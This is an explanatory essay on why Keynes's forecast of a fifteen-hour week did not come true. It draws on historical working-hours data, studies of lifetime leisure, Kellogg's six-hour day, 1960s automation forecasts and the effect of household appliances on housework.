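Keynes (1930) wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* to counter the pessimism of the slump. He predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He thought machines might put people out of work faster than employers found new uses for their labour, but he considered this "technological unemployment" a temporary problem.

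Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, from relative needs, which are for things that lift a person above others. He admitted that relative needs might never be satisfied, but he thought growth would satisfy the absolute ones, and that people would then prefer to give their energies to something other than getting richer. Mankind would face its "permanent problem" of how to use its freedom from economic worry. Keynes dreaded this prospect. He thought the idle rich of his day had mostly failed to solve the problem, and that many wives of well-off men were already miserable because wealth had deprived them of their household tasks.

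Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week as a remedy for too much leisure. He thought that for ages to come people would need some work to be content, so they should share what little remained as widely as possible, and three hours a day would be enough for most of them. He did not calculate the figure from the labor that production would require, though he guessed that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the usual effort. The forecast could therefore fail if people went on wanting more goods than he expected, or if they wanted more work.

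### Annual hours since 1870

*Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) compiles average annual hours per worker for 14 rich countries, six of which are shown here.

| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3,168 | 2,933 | 2,198 | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| Sweden | 3,436 | 2,745 | 2,152 | 2,009 | 1,683 | 1,645 |
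| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| Australia | 2,792 | 2,214 | 2,186 | 2,023 | 1,837 | 1,797 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

Average annual working hours in the 11 European countries fell by 417 between 1870 and 1913, by 551 between 1913 and 1929, and by 651 between 1929 and 2000. The fall between 1913 and 1929, just before Keynes wrote, was the fastest on record. By then, more men had gained the vote, unions had grown, and the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, was promoting the eight-hour day as a common standard.

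Even so, his forecast of a fifteen-hour week, or 780 hours a year, went far beyond the trend. At the average rate of decline from 1870 to 1929, British hours would fall to about 1,600 a year by 2029, and actual hours had almost reached that level by 2000.

The early figures probably exaggerate the decline, because they come from surveys of firms outside farming. Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, point out that manufacturing employed only 20 percent of American workers in 1900 and had longer hours than most other work. Farm workers averaged 46 hours a week over the year, including slack months, and government workers averaged 36. Including all workers lowers the average week in 1900 from 58.5 hours to 53. These figures also suggest that many people who left farms for factories at that time worked more hours a year than before.

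Estimates for the whole world have the same weakness but cover a longer period. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the average worker's annual hours fell from about 3,200 in 1800 to 2,100 in 2025. Hours per person of working age fell by 38 percent. Output per hour rose about 24-fold and output per person about 15-fold.

They describe this as taking 35 to 40 percent of the gain in productivity as free time, which is easy to misread. With unchanged hours, people would have produced 24 times as much as in 1800. They actually produced 15 times as much, so they gave up a little over a third of the possible output. The share looks much smaller in terms of growth rates, because output per hour grew by 1.4 percent a year while hours fell by about 0.2 percent, or one-seventh as fast.

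### Hours per worker and hours per adult

Averages per worker leave out people without jobs, and the number of women with paid jobs has changed a great deal. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, collected labor surveys from 160 countries with 97 percent of the world's population. Their measure of work includes unpaid work on a family farm but not cooking, cleaning or child care. Worldwide, 59 percent of people aged 15 and over work, for an average of 43 hours a week, so the average across all adults is about 25 hours.

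Gethin and Saez found no evidence that people of prime working age work less as their country develops. Americans aged 20 to 59, including those without jobs, averaged about 30 hours a week in 1900 and still do. Men's hours fell and women's paid hours rose by a similar amount. Teenagers and older people do work less in richer countries, because more of them are in school or have a public pension. Among countries with similar schooling and pensions, Gethin and Saez found no relationship between national income and the hours of the young and old.

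The two sets of global estimates conflict less than they seem to. Most of the decline that Andreescu and colleagues measured came between 1860 and 1980, before most of the surveys that Gethin and Saez use. Andreescu and colleagues also count people as working-age from 15, which includes teenagers who would once have had jobs. Hours per working-age person have been roughly stable in recent decades because more women have taken paid work, as Gethin and Saez would expect.

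The two changes did not cancel out for individuals, even where they do in the totals. A woman who took a job in 1970 usually kept doing much of the housework, which neither total counts.

### Free time over a British lifetime

A weekly average also leaves out the years after a person stops working. In *The 15-Hour Week*, later published in *Economica*, Crafts (2021) recalculated Keynes's forecast for British men with those years included.

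Crafts began with the usual comparison of waking hours left after paid work. A person who sleeps eight hours a night has 112 waking hours a week. British men averaged 2,500 hours of paid work in 1931, or 48.1 a week, which left 63.9 for home production and leisure. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would leave 97, an increase of 51.8 percent. By 2011 men's paid work had fallen to 1,840 hours a year, which left 76.6 hours a week, an increase of 19.9 percent. British output per person was already a little over five times its 1931 level, as Keynes's growth forecast implied, but working hours had fallen far less than he predicted.

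Crafts then estimated how long a 20-year-old man could expect to be retired. For each age from 50 to 89, Crafts multiplied the chance that the man would live that long and retire at that age by the years he could then expect to live, and added up the results. The estimates assume that the death rates and retirement patterns of the starting year, 1931 or 2011, would stay the same throughout the man's life. Expected retirement rose from 4.66 years in 1931 to 16.37 in 2011. Longer lives account for 8.79 of the 11.71 extra years, and earlier retirement for the rest.

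A man's expected free time is his expected waking hours after age 20, minus his expected working years multiplied by annual working hours. For 1931 that is 47.1 × 5,844 − (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500, or about 169,000 hours. For 2011 it is 59.4 × 5,844 − (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,840, or about 268,000. The increase is 58.4 percent, nearly three times the weekly figure, and 69 percent of the increase comes after retirement.

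Keynes made no lifetime forecast, so Crafts constructed one by assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 for everyone still working, and the modest gains in life expectancy that experts in the 1930s predicted.

| Hours a 20-year-old man could expect | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes-style forecast for 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 106,100 | 79,175 | 35,233 |
| Home production | 12,183 | 44,496 | 13,025 |
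| Leisure | 156,969 | 223,463 | 245,695 |
| Paid work as a share of waking time | 38.5% | 22.8% | 12.0% |

In this forecast, men's home production and leisure together would have risen by 53.0 percent, slightly less than the actual 58.4 percent. Leisure alone rose by only 42.4 percent, compared with 56.5 percent in the forecast, because men did far more home production as their wives went out to work. Nobody kept comparable time diaries in Britain in 1931, so Crafts guessed that men then did half as much home production as in the early 1970s. Other plausible guesses put the rise in leisure between 37 and 48 percent.

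Men's free time beat Keynes's forecast only if the forecast assumes the life expectancy of his day. If he had foreseen how long men would live and be retired in 2011, and had kept his fifteen-hour week, the same formula would give a rise in free time of about 85 percent. Longer lives add free hours even if nobody chooses to work less. The share of waking time that men spend in paid work accounts for this, and it fell a little over halfway from its 1931 level to the level he forecast.

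### How much leisure did Americans gain?

American researchers disagree about whether leisure rose much. In *Measuring Trends in Leisure*, Aguiar and Hurst (2007) used five surveys between 1965 and 2003 in which people recorded what they did during a day. Leisure rose by roughly 6 to 9 hours a week for men and 4 to 8 for women, depending on which activities count. Under the definition they preferred in their working paper, men gained 7.9 hours and women 6.0. Men did less paid work, while women did about five more hours of it a week but about 11 fewer hours of home production.

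By contrast, Ramey and Francis found that Americans aged 14 and over gained only about four hours of leisure a week between 1900 and 2005. People aged 25 to 54 had gained five hours by 1980 but lost them by 2005. Teenagers and young adults did much less paid work, but school took up almost all the time they saved. The high schools that gave farm children a way into office work therefore reduced their paid hours without giving them much more leisure. People aged 65 and over gained the most, 14 hours a week.

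Some of the conflict comes from the dates, since Aguiar and Hurst start in 1965, just as women's home production began to fall sharply. Some comes from which people are included in the average. In their working paper, Aguiar and Hurst noted that a 2005 draft by Ramey and Francis had averaged over the whole population, including children. If adults have 35 hours of leisure a week and children have 55, average leisure drops from 43 hours to 40 when children fall from 40 percent of the population to 25 percent, even though neither group has less leisure than before. But the 2009 version starts at age 14 and reports each age group separately, so the falling share of children cannot explain the conflict over people aged 25 to 54.

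The differences between the two studies' results probably come from their data and definitions. Aguiar and Hurst took paid hours from time diaries, while Ramey and Francis took them mainly from employment statistics. Leisure is also hard to define. Ramey and Francis considered whether a household could pay someone else to do a task, whether the task was necessary to maintain the household's standard of living, and how much people enjoyed it. They classed most child care as home production but playing with children as leisure.

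The choice of what to count as work can even change whether men or women appear to have worked more. Aguiar and Hurst estimate that in 1965 men did 61 hours of paid and unpaid work a week and women 54. Andreescu and colleagues estimate 50 hours for men and 55 for women in North America, Australia and New Zealand between 1960 and 1980. *Women Have Always Worked More Than Men*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, extends Ramey and Francis's series to 2023 and also finds that women worked more. Much of the disagreement may come from how the estimates treat child care, since women did most of it.

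Even the larger estimate of the gain is small by Keynes's standard. American production workers had a 48-hour week in 1929, so a fifteen-hour week would have freed 33 hours. The 7.9 hours that men gained in Aguiar and Hurst's data are about a quarter of that. Over a lifetime, the American record resembles the British one. Ramey and Francis found that total lifetime leisure rose by almost 50 percent, nearly all of it because people lived longer.

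### Income and substitution effects

Economists usually begin with two effects of a pay rise on working hours. Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour for 40 hours a week, or $800, and the wage doubles. The worker could now earn $800 in 20 hours, so the income effect encourages taking time off. But an hour off now costs $40 in lost pay instead of $20, so the substitution effect encourages staying at work. Keynes implicitly assumed that the income effect would be much stronger. In many later economic models, the two effects cancel exactly, so hours stay the same however high wages rise.

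Andreescu and colleagues estimated the balance from two centuries of data. In their central estimate, hours fall by about 0.15 percent for each 1 percent rise in output per hour:

hours = constant × (output per hour)^−0.15

If output per hour and the wage both double, hours fall to 2^−0.15, or 0.90, of their old level. The worker in the example goes from 40 hours to 36 and earns $1,440, so he or she takes most of the raise as pay and a small part as free time.

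The formula fits British men well. Their output per hour rose about sevenfold between 1931 and 2011, assuming it grew as fast as the whole economy's. Since 7^−0.15 is 0.75, the formula predicts that a 48-hour week would shrink to 36 hours, and the actual average was 35. Keynes's forecast required hours to respond much more strongly to productivity. Producing eight times as much in 15 hours as in 48 would take a 26-fold rise in output per hour, and the exponent would have to be about −0.36 for hours to fall that far.

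The formula could fit even if workers did not choose their hours. Andreescu and colleagues think the exponent mostly reflects politics, and their main evidence is timing. By their share-of-gains method, people took 41 percent of productivity gains as free time between 1860 and 1980, when unions and workers' parties were growing or strong. They took none between 1800 and 1860 or after 1980, when hours per working-age person rose slightly even though output per hour was growing. Part of the recent change comes from women entering paid work, but hours per worker have also responded only about half as strongly since 1980 as over the whole period.

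This view is harder to apply to self-employed people, because no employer or union sets their hours, yet their hours have tended to move in the same direction as employees'. Andreescu and colleagues attribute this to social norms, but the same pattern would appear if people wanted more free time as they grew richer (the income effect). The income effect does not easily explain recent decades, however, since less-educated Americans gained the most leisure while better-educated Americans' pay rose faster.

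### New goods

Keynes may have underestimated how many new things people would want to buy. British consumption per person rose 4.7 times between 1931 and 2011, so most of the gain went into spending. But that does not show whether new goods kept people at work, because people who worked long hours for other reasons would also have had more to spend. Crafts lists new goods among the standard explanations but does not test them.

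The historian Jan de Vries similarly argued that European households worked more during the Industrial Revolution to buy the new goods on sale. Andreescu and colleagues doubt this because British people's average height fell between the 1770s and the 1840s, which suggests that their living standards were getting worse. Workers in that position are more likely to have lacked the power to refuse longer hours.

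Some new goods replace time at home and so make a job more attractive. Aguiar and Hurst set this out in a simple model. A person divides time between paid work, home tasks such as making meals, and pure leisure. The share of time spent in paid work is

δ ÷ (1 + w^(1−σ))

where *w* is the wage relative to the price of goods, δ is how much the person values the results of home tasks, and σ measures how easily bought goods replace time in those tasks. Let δ be 0.5. At a wage of 1, the person spends 25 percent of the time in paid work. If the wage rises to 4 and σ is 2, meaning that takeout food and the like are good substitutes for cooking, paid work rises to 40 percent. If σ is 0.5, so that goods need time to go with them, it falls to 17 percent.

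The first case resembles what happened to women, who replaced home production with paid work. But leisure stays at half the person's time in every version, because the model fixes it there. The model can explain why women moved into jobs, but not why leisure grew or why it did not grow more. New goods can also make free time more valuable. The economist Dora Costa credits cheaper and more varied recreation with making retirement more enjoyable, which gives people a reason to work less.

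### Rivalry over rank

Keynes's argument is weakest on relative needs. If people work partly to have more than their neighbors, growth never satisfies that desire, because the neighbors are getting richer too. Rank is relative, so each person may also gain by working longer, but the group gains nothing if everyone does. A worker who would like a shorter week might therefore refuse it unless colleagues took one too.

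Inequality should lengthen working hours, because moving up the pay scale raises income more when pay gaps are wide. The economists Linda Bell and Richard Freeman used this argument to explain why Americans came to work longer than Germans. Huberman and Minns tested it for 1870 to 1900 and concluded that inequality lengthened hours in the New World. Their estimates support this for the United States and Canada, but in Australia wider pay gaps went with shorter hours. The American effect was also small. Doubling the gap between the highest and lowest wages went with about half a percent more hours, or about 20 minutes on a 59-hour week.

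Another way to judge the role of rivalry is to ask how much people would gain if everyone's hours fell together. Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan (2025), in *Should Friday be the New Saturday?*, compared the hours Germans work with the hours they want. They estimated that a weekly limit of 37 hours would be best for Germany and that the gain would be worth 0.6 to 1.2 percent of national income. Married women and highly paid office workers would be among those who gained most. This suggests that some people work longer than they would like, whether because of rivalry or because employers offer few jobs with shorter hours, but not that a coordinated cut would bring Germans anywhere near fifteen hours.

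### Saving for retirement

Crafts proposed an explanation that earlier writers had overlooked. Men who expect to be retired for 16 years have to finance that time while working. Life expectancy at 65 rose from 11.4 years in 1931 to 18.3 in 2011, so a man retiring at 65 in 2011 needed about 1.6 times the assets to spend the same amount each year as in 1931. People whose pensions are tied to final salary also lose pension income if they cut their hours late in their career. For a man entitled to two-thirds of his final pay, going half-time at 55 cost about 8.8 years' pay at the life expectancy of 1931 and 11 at that of 2011, compared with five without a pension.

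But saving can explain only a small part of the gap. Suppose people spend the same amount every year from age 20 until death and earn no interest. In 1931 each working year had to pay for 47.1 ÷ 42.4, or 1.11, years of spending. In 2011 it had to pay for 59.4 ÷ 43.0, or 1.38. That is about 24 percent more, which would lengthen a 15-hour week to nearly 19 hours, while the actual average was 35. Interest on savings would shrink the effect further, and paying for state pensions through taxes does not change the basic arithmetic.

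### Liking for work

Keynes may also have been wrong about how much work people want. *Revisiting Keynes' predictions about work and leisure* (Kaplan, Aitken and colleagues, 2025), a discussion among organizational psychologists, cites experiments in which people valued money more when they had earned it by effort. Jobs also provide structure, company and purpose. One contributor, Timothy Ballard, adds that volunteering, hobbies and family life can provide the same things, so a liking for effort does not explain why people spend 35 to 40 hours a week at a paid job. He suggests that norms explain the rest, since many employers treat long hours as a sign of commitment.

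A more direct test is how much people enjoy their jobs compared with other activities. In a 1985 American survey reported by Ramey and Francis, people rated work at 7 out of 10. They rated housework 5.8 and laundry 4.8, but watching television 7.8, reading 8.3 and playing sports 9.2. People therefore had some reason to prefer a job to more home production, but not to more leisure. The comparison is imperfect because an average rating for work does not show how people feel about the fortieth hour, which is the one they would give up first.

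### Europe and the United States

Americans now work much more than Germans or the French, though output per hour in the three countries is nearly the same. According to Andreescu and colleagues, output per person is 20 to 30 percent higher in the United States than in the leading European countries entirely because Americans work more hours. Preferences for goods, rank or work would have to differ a great deal between rich countries to explain this gap in hours.

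The economist Edward Prescott attributed Europe's shorter working hours to high taxes, which reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour. Gethin and Saez found that hours are lower in countries with higher taxes on labor. But these countries also tend to limit working hours, require paid leave and have more workers on formal contracts. After allowing for these differences, they found no separate effect of taxes on hours. European hours had also fallen a long way before taxes reached modern levels.

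Paid leave is the clearest difference. In 2000 Germans had 42.5 days of vacation and public holidays and Americans had 20. Huberman and Minns calculated that this difference accounts for 45 percent of the gap in their annual hours. In the 1930s several European governments made paid vacations a legal right. In the United States, where the law still sets no minimum, employers offered them voluntarily, and more than half of 300 firms in one survey had suspended or dropped their plans after the Depression began.

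Laws may reflect what people already wanted. Huberman and Minns found that in 1870, long before any law on paid leave, Germans had 13 days off a year and Americans had four. They suggest that Americans, Canadians and Australians lived closer to their workplaces and so had less reason to cut down on commuting by working fewer, longer days. With only 14 countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of distance from the countries' other differences. Huberman and Minns also argue that workers' political power shortened European hours before 1913, but voter turnout, their measure of that power, had no effect they could reliably distinguish from zero.

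Politics matters for forecasts of working hours as well as for their history. Andreescu and colleagues sketch a future in which output per hour worldwide rises about sevenfold by 2100 and the average worker's year falls from today's 2,100 hours to 1,000, or 25 hours a week for 40 weeks. By their own formula, that rise in output per hour would reduce the year only to about 1,570 hours. They think the history of working time shows that shorter hours require large political movements and new laws, and that future movements will need new strategies.

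## Leisure that was expected: Kellogg's six-hour day, the 1960s forecasts and household appliances

In 1930, the year of Keynes's essay, Kellogg's cut the week of most of its factory workers from 48 hours to 36. Some departments kept the shorter hours until 1984. Over the same half-century, engineers, journalists and government advisers kept predicting a much shorter week for everyone, and people expected electric appliances to give housewives more free time. Machines raised output per hour in factories and kitchens, but free time grew much less than expected.

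### Six hours at Kellogg's

W.K. Kellogg's plant in Battle Creek, Michigan, ran three eight-hour shifts a day. On December 1, 1930, as unemployment rose, Kellogg replaced them with four six-hour shifts, which required a fourth crew. According to the historian Benjamin Hunnicutt, who interviewed and surveyed hundreds of people about the plant, Kellogg also believed that shorter hours would give workers the freedom that higher output had made possible.

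The best evidence on the early years comes from *A Study of a Change from 8 to 6 Hours of Work* (Best, 1933), by Ethel Best of the Women's Bureau. It draws on payroll records and interviews with 434 of the plant's women. Best found that the number of women on the payroll rose from 298 to 415 within about two months.

Hunnicutt writes that workers received seven hours' pay for six hours' work in the first year and their full former pay in the second. Best's figures for women do not support the claim about the second year. The company had raised women's hourly rates by 25 percent by 1932, so six hours' work paid about 6 percent less than the old eight-hour day. The company also stopped paying more for evening and night work. Of the 196 women whose pay Best could compare, 77 percent earned less in April 1932 than in September 1930, nearly all of them by less than 20 percent. But consumer prices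 fell by about a sixth over those months, so many of these women could buy as much as before. Hunnicutt may be right about the men, whom the company guaranteed at least $4 a day.

Managers told Best that the plant produced more each day, though she gives no output figures. Ending the lunch break may explain some of the gain. Under the old schedule, the machines ran during meals with too few people to tend them, and women said breakdowns and spoiled work became less common once the breaks ended. But each machine still needed operators around the clock, and an hour of a woman's work now cost up to 25 percent more, so output per hour had to rise by a similar amount to keep the labor cost of a box of cereal the same. Hunnicutt attributes part of the rise in productivity to new machinery, which the company might have installed even without the shorter shifts.

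About 85 percent of the women who gave an opinion liked the six-hour day. Some had joined after the change and were comparing it with longer hours elsewhere. Among women who had worked both schedules at the plant, 77 percent preferred the shorter one. Most of those who disliked it mentioned their lower pay. Women who were widowed, separated or divorced were about twice as likely as the others to object, presumably because they had no second wage.

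The change freed 12 hours a week, and more than half of the women spent them mainly on home duties. Only about one in eight named recreation alone as their main use of the time, and one in 25 named study or other self-improvement. Some women washed clothes they had previously sent to a laundry. Much of the freed time therefore went into work at home instead of leisure. Few seem to have regretted this. One woman could finish her housework in the morning and go out with her husband in the evening, which she had not done for 12 years. Another was taking flying lessons. Decades later, a former worker told Hunnicutt that canning food at home had been when her family was "the most together". Hunnicutt also believes that clubs, churches and amateur sports gained from the extra time, but acknowledges having no hard data.

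### The end of the six-hour day

Managers turned against the six-hour shift after 1938. The union wanted it for every department, including some that had stayed on eight hours because they needed flexible schedules. The union had also won better pensions and insurance, which cost the company about the same per worker regardless of hours. If these benefits cost $1 a day per worker, 24 hours of labor would cost $3 in benefits with three workers on eight-hour shifts and $4 with four on six-hour shifts. By then Kellogg had handed management to a banker who did not share his ideals.

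The plant went back to eight hours during the Second World War under a government order. Workers voted three to one in 1945, and again in 1946, to return to six hours, although the company offered them more money to stay on eight. Management then insisted that workers be free to choose longer hours. Senior men in skilled jobs chose them and tried to persuade others, and one department after another voted for eight hours during the 1950s and 1960s. After 1960 most of the remaining six-hour workers were women.

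Hunnicutt argues that a change in culture ended the six-hour day. In the 1930s and 1940s, both men and women talked about earning "enough" and sharing work with the unemployed. Later, the eight-hour men insisted that nobody could have enough money and described short hours as suitable for housewives and "lazy, sissy men". In Hunnicutt's view, these men gained status from work and stood to lose it if home and community became equally important. In *Kellogg's Six-Hour Day*, Hunnicutt adds that managers had also come to see progress as providing more work rather than freeing people from it.

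Housework is a simpler explanation for the split between men and women, however. In 1932, 55 percent of the married women who preferred six hours gave home duties as the main reason, compared with 4 percent of the single women. A man whose wife did the housework had less to do with two extra hours at home. As wages rose, he also gave up more pay by taking those hours off, which is the substitution effect again. Hunnicutt's account better explains why men who had voted for six hours in 1946 later mocked it, though many of the people whose recollections he uses were looking back over several decades.

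Kellogg's six-hour day ended because of company pressure, and attitudes had little to do with it. In 1984 the company threatened to move most of the plant's jobs to other cities unless the last six-hour departments gave up their schedule. Their workers voted on December 11 to accept eight hours.

### Short-week forecasts from the 1930s to 1970

Like Keynes, several American engineers and writers forecast a much shorter working week. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* quotes their forecasts from *The Economy of Abundance* (1934), a book by the economist Stuart Chase. The technocrats, who wanted engineers to run the economy, promised every North American family $20,000 a year for a 16-hour week. The engineer Charles Steinmetz foresaw a two-hour day. Walter Polakov thought that 24 hours a week would be enough, with two weeks' vacation.

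Most of these estimates came from dividing the output people would need by what the best methods could produce per hour. The result depends heavily on what counts as a need. The inventor Buckminster Fuller calculated that four million Americans each working 364 hours a year could meet the whole population's survival needs, but nothing more. That is 1.46 billion hours, or about 12 a year for each American.

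Chase may not have meant such figures as forecasts. He argued that private industry wasted labor and that central planning could double the standard of living, so he was describing what industry could do under different management. If the estimates were only about capacity, the later record of working hours cannot refute them, though it can refute the assumption that people would stop wanting more once they had what the calculation allowed for.

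Later forecasters extended past trends instead. EconoSpeak (2015), an economics blog, reprints a July 1954 article in which *Fortune*'s Daniel Seligman estimated that American workers had taken about 40 percent of the gains in productivity since 1929 as leisure. He projected that if this continued and productivity grew by 2 or 3 percent a year, a 32-hour week would be normal outside farming in about 25 years. His arithmetic is sound, since at 2.5 percent growth hours would fall by about 1 percent a year, and a 40-hour week would shrink to 31 hours after 25 years.

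But 1929 was a misleading starting point, because much of the fall in hours since then had come during the Depression and with a 1938 law requiring extra pay for overtime, and neither was likely to happen again. In Huberman and Minns's figures, American annual working hours fell by only 3 percent between 1950 and 1973.

Politicians made similar predictions. Vice President Richard Nixon said in his 1956 campaign that automation would make a four-day week possible. Sandwichman (2017), in *Why You Can't Have a Shorter Workweek*, quotes his later reply to a Michigan voter that a 32-hour week was impossible for now because industry was not yet efficient enough. In 1970, some forecasters were still predicting a three-day week, according to Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014). The average week in 2014 was 34 hours, a figure that includes many part-time workers.

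### The Triple Revolution and the automation commission

By the early 1960s, after several years of high unemployment, many people feared that automation would bring joblessness instead of leisure. In March 1964 more than thirty writers, academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The group included the chemist Linus Pauling, the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed with most of it. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

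The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) reasoned that automated machines could produce almost unlimited goods with little labor, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job. As machines replaced them, they would buy less, so companies would produce less and cut more jobs. This would create a permanent class of poor and jobless people in a country able to supply everyone. The committee proposed an adequate income for every person as a right, with public works, housing and a large expansion of teaching to ease the transition.

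The committee cited recent figures. Output per hour had risen by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and the committee estimated that the true number of people who wanted work was twice the official four million. Of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, it credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000. But 1957 was the peak of a boom and 1962 was part of a weak recovery, so comparing those two years understates the normal rate of hiring.

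Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the view that a "glut of productivity" would soon make paid work obsolete. The commission found that output per hour had grown by about 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent over the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. Outside farming, the growth rate had risen less, from 2 percent to 2.5 percent.

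The commission explained unemployment with a simple condition. Unemployment stays level when

growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labor force − decline in average hours

The commission put annual growth in the late 1960s at 2.8 percent for output per hour and 1.9 percent for the labor force, with hours falling by about 0.3 percent a year. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. It had grown by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment had risen. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and concluded that weak demand had caused the high unemployment, while machines had determined which workers lost their jobs.

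Events supported the commission. Tax cuts and then spending on the Vietnam War raised demand, and private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1970. Black unemployment also fell but remained about twice the white rate, an inequality that had alarmed the committee. But the commission's mandate covered only the next ten years. Two of the committee's signatories, Robert Theobald and the auto worker James Boggs, expected machines to take the newly created jobs as well, the defining condition of full automation. The economy of the 1960s did not test that idea, because employers still needed people for the new jobs.

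In the commission's condition, a faster fall in hours has the same effect as faster growth in output. Johnson asked the commission to consider how long people should work. Its members included the auto workers' leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. After long debate, they reported that they could not agree on any meaningful recommendation. They did expect people to take some of the growth in productivity as leisure, perhaps through longer vacations, sabbaticals or earlier retirement.

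Americans got much more of this leisure in retirement than in vacations. Kreps (1968), in *Lifetime Allocation of Work and Leisure*, had already found a trend toward retirement before 65 in the United States, but nothing comparable in Britain, West Germany, Sweden or Switzerland.

### Appliances and the hours of housework

A 1920 article in the *Ladies' Home Journal* estimated that appliances could save a family of four 18.5 hours of housework a week. The machines spread quickly. *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) reports that about a quarter of American homes had electricity in 1917 and four-fifths by 1930. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford workers, 98 had an electric iron at home and 49 had a washing machine. Gas and oil stoves replaced coal stoves, which had spread dust through the kitchen and needed constant attention.

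But housework took nearly as long as before. The sociologist Joann Vanek reported in *Time Spent in Housework* (1974) that full-time housewives spent about 52 hours a week on it in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s. Women who were still full-time housewives in the 1960s may have had more to do at home than those who had taken jobs, so the comparison could hide some decline in hours. Ramey's *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) avoids this problem by including all women of prime working age. Their home production fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours a week between 1900 and 2005.

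Time spent on laundry depends on the number of loads as well as the hours each load takes. Suppose a woman takes three hours to wash a load by hand. Each week she washes two loads and sends two more to a laundry, so she spends six hours washing. A machine halves the time per load, but she now washes all four loads at home and still spends six hours. If the family then expects clean shirts every day and she washes a fifth load, she spends seven and a half. People wanted much more cleanliness as washing became faster, whereas they wanted little more food as it became cheaper.

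Standards rose in other ways too. Cowan notes that indoor plumbing ended the work of carrying and heating water but gave housewives a bathroom to keep spotless. Early washing machines saved effort more than time, because someone had to stand by to add soap, stop the machine and put the clothes through a wringer. Cowan relies mainly on magazine articles and advertisements, which are better evidence of what middle-class women owned and what advertisers urged on them than of how they spent their days.

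Cowan (1985) argues that household appliances mainly took over tasks that men, children and servants had done. A gas stove, for instance, ended the need to chop and carry fuel, often a job for men and boys, but the wife still had to cook. A middle-class woman whose mother had employed a maid could own every appliance on the market and still do more housework than her mother had.

### Stevenson's account of the housewife's problem

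Cowan and Ramey explain how women spent their time, while the American economist Betsey Stevenson focuses more on what housework meant to them. Her essay on artificial general intelligence, *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes appliances as a technology that could have wiped out the job of expert homemaker. Families came to depend less on a woman's skill at making clothes or cooking from raw ingredients. Higher standards kept her busy, but the work felt less necessary. In *The Feminine Mystique* (1963), Betty Friedan called the resulting unhappiness "the problem that has no name". Stevenson argues that the unhappiness eased as women found other roles in education, public life and paid work. Women's participation in the labor force rose from under a third to 60 percent by the end of the century.

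In 1976 Cowan had criticized a similar theory, in which sociologists argued that industry left wives with few useful tasks and that this explained divorce and the women's movement. She replied that they had little evidence and were comparing different kinds of families, such as a farm household of 1750 and a city household of 1950. A fair comparison would follow the same social class over time. A middle-class wife who lost her servants became more necessary to the household, even with a vacuum cleaner.

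Legal and social barriers could also have caused the unhappiness on their own. Stevenson lists several, including limits on women's paid work and bank accounts. Before the Second World War many school districts and offices refused to employ married women, and until the Civil Rights Act of 1964 most American employers could legally turn down a woman because of her sex. The National Commission found in 1966 that prejudice against hiring women was still widespread. Friedan began her research with a questionnaire to her former classmates at Smith College, a women's college. Few employers would let its graduates use their education, so they had good reason to feel that their lives lacked purpose, whatever appliances they owned.

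Higher wages and the growth of office work explain much of women's move into jobs. The timing of the decline in housework also supports this explanation, because two-thirds of the fall that Ramey measured came after 1965, when most homes already had the basic appliances. Appliances probably made it easier to combine a job with a household, and the economists Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu argued in *Engines of Liberation* (2005) that appliances were a major cause of the rise in married women's employment. Their argument is that appliances saved time, and it does not require housework to have lost its meaning.

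Separating these causes would require comparing women with similar rights and wages whose homes got electricity at different dates, and asking them about their sense of purpose. Nobody seems to have done this at the time. The women at Kellogg's are a limited check. Most of them also spent their freed hours on home duties, and they valued the time. Unlike Friedan's classmates, they had jobs and wages of their own, which fits Stevenson's point about roles better than her point about necessity. But Stevenson and the economist Justin Wolfers found that American women's reported happiness declined while their opportunities were expanding, so new roles did not reliably make women happier.

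### Control over freed time

At Kellogg's, workers could keep the six-hour day while the whole plant voted on it. After the company let groups choose separately, workers who stayed on six hours earned less than colleagues who worked longer, and fewer workers wanted short hours. When the last groups refused to give up the six-hour day, the company could threaten to move their jobs. The forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s mostly calculated how much time machines could free without asking who would have the power to claim it. Reuther and Watson, whose organizations had some of that power, could not agree. Older people gained more leisure partly because public pensions let them stop work without an employer's permission.

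A housewife had no employer to set her hours, but she had limited control over any time she saved, because her family could expect more of her and most employers would not offer her a career instead. Workers who control their time may still choose money, as many of the men at Kellogg's did. After more jobs opened to women, they split the time they saved on housework about equally between paid work and leisure, as Aguiar and Hurst's time diaries show.

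## How work felt as farm and factory jobs gave way

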